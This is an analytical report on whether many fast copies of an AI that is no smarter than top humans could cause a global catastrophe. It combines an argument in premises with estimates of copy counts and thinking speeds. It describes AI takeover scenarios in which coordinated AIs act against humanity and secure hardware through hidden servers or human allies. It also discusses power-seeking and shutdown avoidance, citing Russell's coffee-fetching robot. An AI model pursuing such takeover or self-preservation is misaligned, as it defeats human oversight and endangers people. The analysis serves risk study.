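# Whether a very fast, numerous AI could cause global catastrophe even if less intelligent than the smartest humans

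## The claim and the argument for it

Some writers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) systems no smarter than capable people could cause a global catastrophe, because one trained AI can run as many copies at once and each copy may think much faster than a person. On this account, a hundred million competent engineers working toward the same goal would be formidable even if none of them were a genius. Most warnings about AI catastrophe instead concern a machine far smarter than any human.

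The claim matters partly because much scepticism about AI risk is scepticism about superintelligence, a mind that greatly outperforms the best human minds. In Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), a podcast interview, the host Robert Wiblin described people who think that being smarter brings steeply declining returns, or that the world is too unpredictable for even a genius to plan around. Someone who holds either view still has to consider the danger from sheer numbers of AIs. Wiblin thought it was a shame that so few people had made the argument from numbers, and partly blamed himself.

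### Copies, speed and quality

A current AI model is a large file of numbers. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text and practice problems and gradually adjust the numbers until the model performs well. This takes a long time and a great many specialised chips. Afterwards, anyone who has the file can run a copy of the model on each suitable machine they have. The copies start with identical knowledge and skill, even if people then give them different jobs.

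Copying an AI is cheap because the expensive part, developing it, happens only once. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares AI with ordinary software such as Windows, which cost Microsoft a fortune to develop but costs very little to run on one more computer. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts AIs with humans, who take decades to raise and train. A company can duplicate an AI in its finished, "adult" state as often as it likes.

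Each running copy occupies chips and uses electricity, so the stock of chips limits the number of copies. It is also unclear how many copies equal one worker. Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on the comparison in their supplement because they think a single AI instance may never be much like a single person. A safer unit is the human-equivalent worker, the amount of AI computation that does as much of a given kind of work as one person does in a working day. A copy that works around the clock might count as several of these for translation and as a small fraction of one for running a laboratory.

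*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group, compares the ways a mind can improve to the ways a baker can, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had drawn a similar distinction for minds in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book the group was reading, and most later writers use his terms.

A speed superintelligence, in Bostrom's definition, can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several factors of ten. Call the number of times faster its speed multiple. At a speed multiple of a million, such a mind would get through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. (The arithmetic is easy to check: a thousand years is about 8.8 million hours, and a millionth of that is a little under nine hours.)

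A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Bostrom illustrates it with MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, and new technology arrives very quickly. The example supports the claim about ordinary AIs less than it seems to, because much of MegaEarth's power comes from its rare geniuses, and a billion copies of one model contain none. Whatever the group achieves beyond a single copy has to come from division of labour, repeated attempts and the pooling of results.

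Quality superintelligence is the hardest of the three to picture. Bostrom defines it as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". He explains the second part by analogy, saying that its intelligence would be at least as far above ours as ours is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Elephant brains probably have more raw computing power than ours, but elephants lack certain abilities, above all complex language. Presumably no herd of elephants could make up for that, however large it was or however fast its members thought. Quality of intelligence in this sense depends on which problems a single mind can solve at all. The claim in this report is about AIs that have an advantage over humans in number and speed but not in quality.

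Bostrom separates what a form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first building something else. The three forms differ in what they can do directly. Speed is best for tasks with a long series of steps that each depend on the last. A collective is best for tasks whose parts can be done in parallel and checked separately, and for tasks that need many kinds of expertise. Neither advantage fully substitutes for the other. *Superintelligence 5* notes that a person who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one.

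Bostrom thinks that higher-quality intelligence has, in a vague sense, the greatest reach, because some problems may be beyond any number of ordinary minds. These are probably problems with many interlocking parts and no intermediate results that can be checked independently. He doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which was written by one recluse. He adds that some kinds of strategic thinking and scientific breakthrough might belong in the same class as great novels. If they do, greater numbers alone may not be enough for some of the work needed to cause a catastrophe.

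Indirect reach is the same for all three forms, because any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Bostrom says present-day humanity has the same indirect reach, assuming we will eventually be able to build a superintelligence, though he expects that any of the three forms could do so much sooner than we could. If a large population of ordinary AIs designed a brilliant successor and the successor did the harm, the ordinary AIs would have caused the catastrophe only in the sense that their human builders did. The claim is therefore best read as being about direct reach, meaning what such AIs could do with the minds they have, which keeps it distinct from the familiar warning about superintelligence.

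### What "less intelligent" means

Here, an AI is "less intelligent than the smartest humans" if a single copy, given as much time as it can use, fails at some important problems that the best human experts can solve. Speed doesn't count in this comparison. The definition also leaves open what a million copies could do together, which is the question in dispute.

No single rank describes a real AI's intelligence, because the same system may exceed the best humans at some tasks and fall below ordinary workers at others. "Less intelligent" therefore has to mean that each copy of the AI falls short of the smartest humans in some ability that matters, such as judgement or originality, even if it matches or exceeds them in others.

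One might object that the whole claim is a matter of words. If a group of AIs outperforms every human being, then surely the group is a superintelligence, and the supposedly new claim collapses into the old one. As far as groups go, Bostrom's definition answers this. A collective superintelligence must vastly outdo every cognitive system that now exists, including firms, scientific communities and humankind as a whole. He remarks that a 50% increase in the world's population would not come close. Beating any one person is a much lower bar, and plenty of familiar organisations clear it. One participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion observed that Wal-Mart and South Korea are both more general and more powerful as problem-solvers than any living individual, and hardly anyone calls Wal-Mart a superintelligence. (Another participant complained, with some justice, that a threshold which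 moves according to the kind of entity under discussion is a strange sort of threshold.)

The objection is stronger against speed. An AI with the mind of a competent accountant, running 10,000 times faster, is a speed superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. But the claim is still substantive even if we call such a system superintelligent. If it is true, more and faster chips could make AI dangerous before anyone discovers how to build a mind better than a human one. A safety test that compared one copy with one expert, at the expert's pace, could also fail to show that many fast copies would be dangerous.

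### The argument in five premises

Writers present the argument in different ways, and few set it out in steps. The version below is an attempt to state explicitly what most of them rely on.

Premise 1: A great many copies of a roughly human-level AI can run at the same time.

Premise 2: Those copies can think considerably faster than people.

Premise 3: Working together, the copies can match the best humans on the work that matters, even though each copy falls short of them.

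Premise 4: Groups of human-level minds have produced technology that altered the world.

Premise 5: Whoever or whatever directs an ability of that order could turn it into a global catastrophe.

Conclusion: AIs that are individually less intelligent than the smartest humans could cause a global catastrophe.

The first two premises concern chips and software, and measurement can largely settle them. The fourth is historical, and the usual example is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Such groups have generally had some brilliant members, so their record is evidence of what ordinary AIs could do only if premise 3 is also true.

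Premise 3 is the part of the argument most open to objection. Its defenders usually argue that AIs should be better than people at working together. Bostrom describes a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, which would avoid the quarrels and divided loyalties that slow human organisations down. Copies might also pool what they learn, so that each has whatever any of them learned in the past hour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that people can exchange thoughts only as fast as they can speak and write, a limit that millions of AI instances would not have. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that AIs could form better collectives than humans, who have trouble acting in very large groups and are prone to groupthink.

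These are real advantages, if they materialise, but they do not resolve the difficulty that Bostrom himself raised. Better coordination helps with problems that can be divided into parts, but does little for others. Bostrom defines a copy clan as sharing a goal, and two copies of a commercial model working for rival customers would not obviously share one. It also seems at least as likely that identical copies would suffer more from groupthink than people do, since they would all be disposed to make the same mistakes. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* also assumes that each AI may far surpass human beings individually, and that the collective advantage multiplies the individual one. The present claim excludes that individual advantage, and it is much less clear what advantage remains without it.

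### What would count as a catastrophe

Premise 5 needs a definition of catastrophe, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supplies a usable one. This philosophical paper is about competition between states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. It defines a catastrophic risk as the chance of an event, or a set of related events, that kills at least 100 million people or has comparable negative moral significance. That death toll is a little over one per cent of humanity. The Black Death would qualify as such an event, but most wars would not.

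The clause about comparable significance covers outcomes in which few people die. The most discussed is permanent disempowerment, the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a world in which people remain numerous and even prosperous but have no meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. Under its definition, people must have lost that influence and permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it. A society that has handed most decisions to machines but could still take them back is therefore not permanently disempowered. Extinction and permanent disempowerment are the extreme cases of global catastrophe, so an argument that establishes neither can still establish a less extreme but dreadful outcome.

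Writers on the subject tend to run together three different amounts of ability that an AI might need.

One relevant amount of intelligence is the amount needed to invent a dangerous new technology. Premises 3 and 4 concern this amount, and it is the one for which quality of intelligence seems most likely to matter.

To overpower humanity, AIs would need what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, using Bostrom's term, call a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources sufficient for complete domination of the world. Gaining one depends on intelligence, but also on factories, weapons, money, allies and how well everyone else resists. They doubt that even a state that reached AGI first, with AIs at least as good as the best humans, could count on dominating its rivals. Their doubt should apply more strongly to weaker AIs, though perhaps not to AIs already working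 inside every country at once.

The last is enough to do mass harm by one narrow means, such as a disease or an attack on computer systems. It may be by far the lowest of the three, because the attacker does not have to win anything or survive the result, and because some of the necessary knowledge already exists. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, argues along these lines. In reply to people who see no cause for worry while AIs cannot even fold clothes, it says that AIs need only "a few specific capabilities to cause catastrophe", such as the ability to create bioweapons. It cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a program for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours the program had produced 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve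 agent VX and some new molecules that may be deadlier. The program was not intelligent in any general sense, but it also could not have caused harm by itself, because someone would still have had to make a chemical in quantity and release it.

If narrow means are enough, premises 3 and 4 are largely unnecessary. The argument then needs to show only that many fast copies of an ordinary mind could carry out a dangerous plan whose elements people already understand. The catastrophe in the conclusion is also smaller, a very large number of deaths rather than the end of human control.

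### The main statements of the argument

Karnofsky's 2022 essay is the fullest early statement of the argument, and it argues for the strongest conclusion, that AIs could "defeat" humanity, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. He first recounts the standard story, taken from Bostrom, of a superintelligence with "cognitive superpowers" that hacks any system, manipulates anyone, and designs weapons that humans could not. He then sets that story aside and assumes instead that AI has roughly human abilities, and that a single system can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do.

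Karnofsky's argument is mostly about population. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first AI with human-like skills could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid professional, such as a scientist, software engineer or quantitative trader. Their earnings could buy or rent hardware to run more copies. Some copies could also make AI software more efficient, so that the same hardware could run more of them, and the growth could compound. Before long, the AIs' economy might be at least as big as the human one. Karnofsky concludes that anything with human-like skills, a population comparable to ours and the aim of disempowering us would be a problem for the whole of civilisation, however clever its members were.

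Speed plays almost no part in Karnofsky's argument. His essay counts copies of an AI roughly as one would count employees, and running them much faster would only add to the total. The argument depends heavily on coordination, because without it the hundreds of millions of copies would just be a very large workforce with many employers. Karnofsky asks the reader to assume that AIs across the world act together against humanity. He argues that a balance of power among companies and governments would then offer little protection, since what matters is the combined strength of the AIs against that of the humans.

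Karnofsky also argues that we would worry if a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We probably would, but those people would have their own power stations and be out of our reach, whereas AIs start on machines that humans own and can switch off. Karnofsky recognises this difference and sketches ways AIs might secure their own hardware, with human allies or hidden servers. His argument depends on some method like these working, and the analogy does not show that any would.

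Karnofsky was blunter in the 2023 interview, saying that one can make the entire case for extreme concern about AI while assuming that AI will never be smarter than a human. But the AIs in Wiblin and Harris's interview are very numerous and "as capable as the most capable humans", which is a stronger assumption than the one examined here. Premise 3 needs little further argument if every copy equals the best human scientists, but it does need one if the copies are merely competent, and Karnofsky does not give one in his remarks.

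In the interview, Karnofsky made two further qualifications that people who repeat the slogan tend to leave out. He said that he would not be very worried if AI passed through the human range gradually, with a decade of systems somewhat below us, another decade about level with us and a third a little above, because society could adapt as it went. Much of his concern, then, is about how suddenly the population of AIs might grow. He also thought it really unclear whether everyone would die if AIs with alien values did take over, since leaving people a pleasant life on one planet might take very little of the AIs' resources. People would still be disempowered in that case, which counts as a global catastrophe on the definition above.

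Karnofsky raises the estimate of what ordinary AIs could do, while Hendrycks and colleagues lower the estimate of what an AI would need to cause harm. Their remark about a few specific capabilities does not rely on speed or vast numbers of copies. The two arguments fit together well, but the paper as a whole does not defend the claim about less intelligent AIs. Its chapter on rogue AIs, which pursue goals against human interests, is largely about the difficulty of controlling systems more intelligent than we are.

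Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a related and better-known scenario in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The resources used to train one model could run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and able to work alone or collaborate as people do. This matches premises 1 and 2, but in Amodei's scenario each instance is also smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any laureate, statesman or technologist, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and he thinks such a country would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if for some reason it chose to.

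He may well be right about that, but it would not establish the claim about ordinary minds. His country has all three of Bostrom's advantages (speed, numbers and quality of thought), and the essay gives no way to tell how much of the danger would remain without the third. A country of 50 million able but unexceptional professionals, thinking at 10 to 100 times our pace, would be different from his, but a national security adviser would still not ignore it.

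### Ability and motive

The five premises concern only whether AIs could cause a catastrophe, not whether they would try. Karnofsky explicitly separates these questions by asking his readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that want to overthrow them, and Amodei calls the words "if it chose to" the key question. Keeping the questions separate prevents a common mistake, which is to answer an argument about what AIs could do by saying that they would have no reason to do it.

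Some people expect AIs to seek power, usually because money, computing power and continued operation are useful for nearly any goal. A system that capably pursues almost any goal therefore has some reason to acquire them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example, repeated by Hendrycks and colleagues, of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is off. An AI trained on a wide range of ambitious tasks might learn a general tendency to seek power and keep it once deployed. Amodei thinks that people who treat this as proof are relying on a vague conceptual argument. The models his company studies do not seem to pursue one goal single-mindedly, and they pick up a range of human-like dispositions from the text they learn from. He accepts the weaker claim that AIs are unpredictable and hard to control, and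 that some of their odd behaviour will be persistent and coherent, some of it possibly destructive.

The motive could also come from people. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that people can use AIs maliciously or recklessly, and that competition may lead people to gradually hand over control even if no AI seeks it. For the narrow kinds of mass harm, one person's intent to cause the harm may be enough, if the copies do what that person asks.

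## How many copies of an AI could run at once

Every estimate of the number of copies divides the computing power that someone has or will have by the computing power needed for one copy, or one human-equivalent worker. The total computing power is fairly well known for recent years because chip sales and company spending are partly public. The amount needed per copy or worker is much less certain, and disagreement about it causes much of the spread in published results, which run from 20,000 workers to nearly two billion copies.

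### Starting from the cost of training

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies uses a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computation it would take to train and run an AI capable of transforming the world. In a footnote to his essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each. He puts that number at 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

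The number running at once could be even higher. If training lasted three months, the chips used for it could run about 1.2 billion such copies simultaneously.

Karnofsky's inputs are guesses about the 2030s, though, and he calls Cotra's report a bounding exercise. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, was Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times less than he assumed. If a run of that size had produced a human-level AI that needed 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the compute used to train it could run about 160,000 copies for a year. By this method, human-level AI would start with fewer copies if it arrived earlier, because training runs would be smaller.

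### From tokens to workers

Researchers can now base estimates on real models and the chips that run them. Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks averaging about three quarters of a word. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), an article for Epoch AI, compares the number of tokens that OpenAI's models produce in a day with the number that a person "processes" in a day's work.

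Researchers began by estimating OpenAI's daily output from GPT-5, then its leading model. Using press reports, they estimated that the company had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and used 44% of it to run models rather than train them or test ideas. Chips that run language models spend much of their time waiting for data, so the researchers assumed that OpenAI got only 5 to 30% of the theoretical performance. That left around 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which implies 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. They also multiplied about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for software developers who pay for direct access, which gave 20 trillion. Combining both calculations, their median estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day.

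The estimate is based on a human thinking speed of 380 words a minute, or around 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives the equivalent of about 80 million workers. But this assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, and there is no particular reason why it should be.

A better conversion uses jobs that people have done against the clock. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AIs can do, has collected software tasks, such as debugging a program, along with the time they take a skilled person. GPT-5 typically spends 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so a full working day's worth costs it 800,000 to 8 million. On that basis OpenAI could field 2.4 to 24 million workers. Denain and colleagues combined the two conversions and arrived at a median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from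 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom. (The article's one-line summary speaks of "tens of millions", which is well above its own median.)

Even 7 million copies would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and hundreds of times the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which is perhaps 10,000 people. The copies would also be cheap. An hour of debugging might cost $50 to $100 from a software engineer and $1 to $10 from GPT-5.

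However, the conversion depends on the kind of work and on which tokens are counted. GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would think while doing the same job, so the same chips can run the equivalent of many more translators than programmers. Much AI use now involves agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps and constantly reread their own earlier work. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, come from text the model has already processed. Dividing that traffic by 240,000 would therefore mostly count rereading as labour.

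An older approach compares the computing power of chips and brains instead of counting tokens. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, OpenAI could run about 116,000 brains' worth of computation. Denain and colleagues round this to 100,000 and mistakenly call it about 500 times smaller than their own estimate of 7 million, which is 60 to 70 times larger.

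Part of the remaining gap comes from the estimates using different units. A copy that runs day and night does the work of three eight-hour shifts, so 116,000 copies would equal about 350,000 human-equivalent workers, a twentieth of 7 million. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for running a human-level AI would raise that to 3.5 million. Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how much computation a brain does, so the two methods don't really conflict.

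*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies the token method to research and estimates that one leading developer's present computing power could sustain a workforce equal to at least millions of top human researchers. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper assumes that OpenAI produces 10¹³ tokens a day and that a researcher's day of work equals 500,000 tokens, the average that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 to 200 million to allow for an error of about ten times in either direction.

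The phrase "top human researchers" depends on Chan and colleagues' stated assumption that AIs with expert ability will cost about as much to run as today's AIs. Their calculation provides no evidence for that assumption. The 500,000 tokens measure how much the models wrote during a day-long task, not whether the result was as good as an expert's. It seems fairer to read the 20 million as the number of day-long research tasks that OpenAI's chips could attempt each day.

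### If each worker is expensive

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the first AIs to match top experts may be much more expensive to run than earlier ones. He wrote *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* after OpenAI announced o3, a model that does better on hard problems when it generates a lot of reasoning about each one. If developers reach expert level by spending heavily on every task, they won't be able to afford to run many copies at once.

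Greenblatt bases his estimate on spending. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing in the year he wrote, or $570,000 an hour. If spending triples every year, it reaches $15 million an hour three years later. A human expert costs perhaps $300 an hour, so that budget would pay for 50,000 experts. If AI costs ten times as much as a human for the same work, the budget would pay for the equivalent of only 5,000 experts working at once. But AIs can work about four times as many hours in a week, which raises the total to 20,000 human equivalents. The spending projection has held up well so far. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.6 million an hour. Greenblatt's trend implies about $5 million an hour for OpenAI in the same year.

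Greenblatt does not expect the scarcity to last and thinks it could plausibly end within three months, though that may be too quick. Since 2023, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. At that rate, with constant spending, 20,000 workers would become a million in about a year and a half.

The 20,000 figure is based on the price of AIs that match top experts, so it is weaker evidence against the claim about ordinary AIs than it may seem. A commenter on the essay imagined AIs with the minimum of human skill costing a hundredth as much as people, while expert-level AIs still cost ten times as much as people. Using the lower price in Greenblatt's calculation gives 20 million workers on the same budget. A developer might well prefer the 20 million for some purposes, and Greenblatt notes that spending less on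 each task and completing more tasks could be a better use of the chips.

### Memory and the number of agents

For agents, memory is usually a tighter limit than the arithmetic speed used in the estimates so far. To write each new token for a copy, a chip has to fetch the model's billions of numbers from memory, along with a record of what that copy has read and written. Many copies can share the model's numbers, but each needs its own record, which grows as the task goes on.

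An estimate of how many copies could run at once can be off by a factor of 40 if it ignores how much text each copy is working with. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the output of the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The chips could write 20 billion tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of text, but only 500 million if it came with 128,000, which is closer to an agent deep in a long task. At a minimum of 35 tokens a second per user, they could serve at most about 570 million short sessions at once, or 14 million long ones.

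*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises the newest estimate, by Epoch AI. Epoch AI calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, could be supplied with the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers are likely to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind today's coding assistants. The result was 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models. Li and Bye add that if these agents never stopped, they would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, whereas the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model.

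Memory is a sensible starting point for estimating how many copies could run, because there is little to spare. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, so chip makers cannot get much more by outbidding other industries. But the amount of memory shipped could overstate the number of agents at work. Li and Bye warn that data-centre construction could delay the hardware's use, and that there may be too little demand for so many agents. They also compare hours rather than output.

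Measured performance may also be only about half of what is calculated, which is a small error for estimates on this subject. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, used an index of how many agents each type of chip should be able to serve, and found that total capacity had grown 4.6-fold while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The GB300 managed only about half its calculated output in a test with the model Kimi K3, according to a Russian news report on the index, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

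### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known forecast of a large AI workforce is in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AIs take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed with 6% of its computing power. But his detailed table lists only 600,000 copies for the last quarter of 2027, each producing 430 tokens a second, which is about 32 times human speed if humans think at ten words a second, as he assumes. Multiplying copies by speed gives a workforce less than half the size of the one he predicts in the text.

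Running each copy faster also reduces the number of copies the same chips can run. In one of Dean's examples, 1,000 future chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Making each copy 30 times faster therefore reduces the number of copies by a factor of 440. Multiplying the highest number of copies from one estimate by the highest speed multiple from another would be a mistake.

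The forecast's chip estimates have held up. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the total above 15 million in January 2026. He expected 100 million by the end of 2027. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that pace the total at the end of 2027 would be around 160 million.

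But Dean's million copies are superintelligent, and he says his figures for the AI workforce depend on the scenario's very rapid progress. His forecast for early 2027 is more relevant here. The AIs are already superhuman at coding, but he describes the model's quality of mind as that of a median human researcher. In this forecast, the company runs 300,000 copies at about 17 times human speed, equivalent to about 5 million people thinking day and night.

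The table sets the main estimates side by side, because some count copies and others count workers.

| Estimate | Computing power | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | As much as one training run of 10³⁰ FLOP | Copies with human-like skills, each running for a year | About 300 million |
| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI, 2025 | Human-equivalent workers, on tasks GPT-5 can do | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
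| Chan and colleagues | One leading developer, 2026 | Researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's | 2 to 200 million |
| *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* | One leading developer, about 2027 | Top experts, at ten times human cost | 20,000 |
| Dean | 6% of one developer's, end of 2027 | Superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed | 1 million |
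| Epoch AI | The world's, from memory shipped through 2027 | Sessions of frontier models running at once | 33 to 171 million |

### What the counts leave out

These figures don't mean that a company could now put millions of AI employees to work on any task, because people can do many tasks at which current AIs fail however many tokens they use. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If a plan contains a step that no copy can do, running another million copies may not help, and someone has to do that step or find a way around it.

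Greenblatt accepted a version of this point in the discussion below his essay. He argued that for an AI that beats the best experts at everything, the number of human equivalents is at least a lower limit, because each one can replace an expert in any field. He agreed that the number does not necessarily mean much for earlier AIs, which have gaps in their abilities. The claim is about those earlier AIs, so a count of them is informative only alongside a list of the tasks it covers.

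The chips are also needed for other work. Most of the 19 trillion tokens in Denain and colleagues' calculation were going to ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI could not redirect them all to its own project without abandoning its customers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators suggest that demand is growing around tenfold. Copies used inside the company also compete with research for computing power. Dean forecasts that in late 2027 a leading developer will use 35% of its computing power for experiments, 22% for producing training data, 20% for training, 13% for customers and only 6% for running AI researchers, because running more of them would leave too few chips for their experiments.

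These are decisions about priorities, though, and whoever controlled the machines could choose differently. A developer in an emergency, or a government that had taken over a developer, could give most of its chips to a single project for a few months.

Any one actor could use much less than the world total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, and much of what Google owns is unavailable to its AI laboratory (Epoch AI, 2026). Suppose one developer had a tenth of the capacity behind the estimate of 33 to 171 million agents, and gave 6% of its share to one project. The project would have between 200,000 and 1 million agents, which could work as many hours as roughly 1 to 4 million full-time employees because they can run around the clock. If the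 developer gave the project its whole share, the project would have about 17 times as many agents.

A single data centre could run such a population. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Denain and colleagues estimate that OpenAI was using less than that to run all its models, so by their median estimate the site could run about 10 million human-equivalent workers. Premise 1 therefore seems to hold for a single large developer, provided the AIs can do the work. Karnofsky's much larger population, comparable to humanity's, needs most of the world's chips and the worldwide coordination that he assumes.

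## What faster thinking can and cannot do

A mind that thinks at 50 times human speed does 50 years of consecutive thinking in one year. Fifty people working in parallel also do 50 years of thinking in that time, but each of them does only one year of it. The difference matters when each step depends on the result of the one before. If programmers looking for a fault need the result of each test to choose the next one, fifty of them can't find it much sooner than one. A single programmer at 50 times normal speed could do a 40-hour week of such debugging in 48 minutes, provided the tests took no time.

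Unlike a single fast mind, a group also has to divide up its task and spend effort on communication. *Superintelligence 5* therefore suggests that a fast mind can do any task at least as well as a comparable group. A group whose members have different knowledge and approaches may be an exception, but that matters less here because copies of one model all start with the same knowledge.

### How fast current models are

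Premise 2 of the argument is that copies can think considerably faster than people. Testing it requires a human speed for comparison. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, or about 5 tokens a second. For human thinking, Denain and colleagues use 380 words a minute, or a little over 8 tokens a second.

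The leading models of September 2026 write roughly 5 to 8 times faster than that thinking speed. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports measured speeds of 45 to 49 tokens a second for OpenAI's model, depending on how much reasoning the user asks for. The company's *Claude Fable 5.1* page reports 55 to 69 for Anthropic's model. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* reports a median of 84 tokens a second for a faster version of OpenAI's model that costs twice as much.

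Specialised chips make a much bigger difference. Cerebras makes very large chips designed to run models quickly. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that uses these chips to run GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, at up to 750 tokens a second. According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026), Artificial Analysis measured the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips at 981 tokens a second, 23 times the median for companies offering that model.

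| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of human thinking speed | Multiple of human reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 45–49 | 5–6 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, standard | 55–69 | 7–8 | 10–13 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast version | 84 | 10 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips | up to 750 | 90 | 140 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 115 | 185 |

These speeds roughly match the 10 to 100 times human speed that Amodei expects. But they overstate AI's advantage, because a model may need many tokens for something a person does in a moment. For example, a model may write several paragraphs of reasoning before it clicks a button on a web page, when a person would see at once which one to press.

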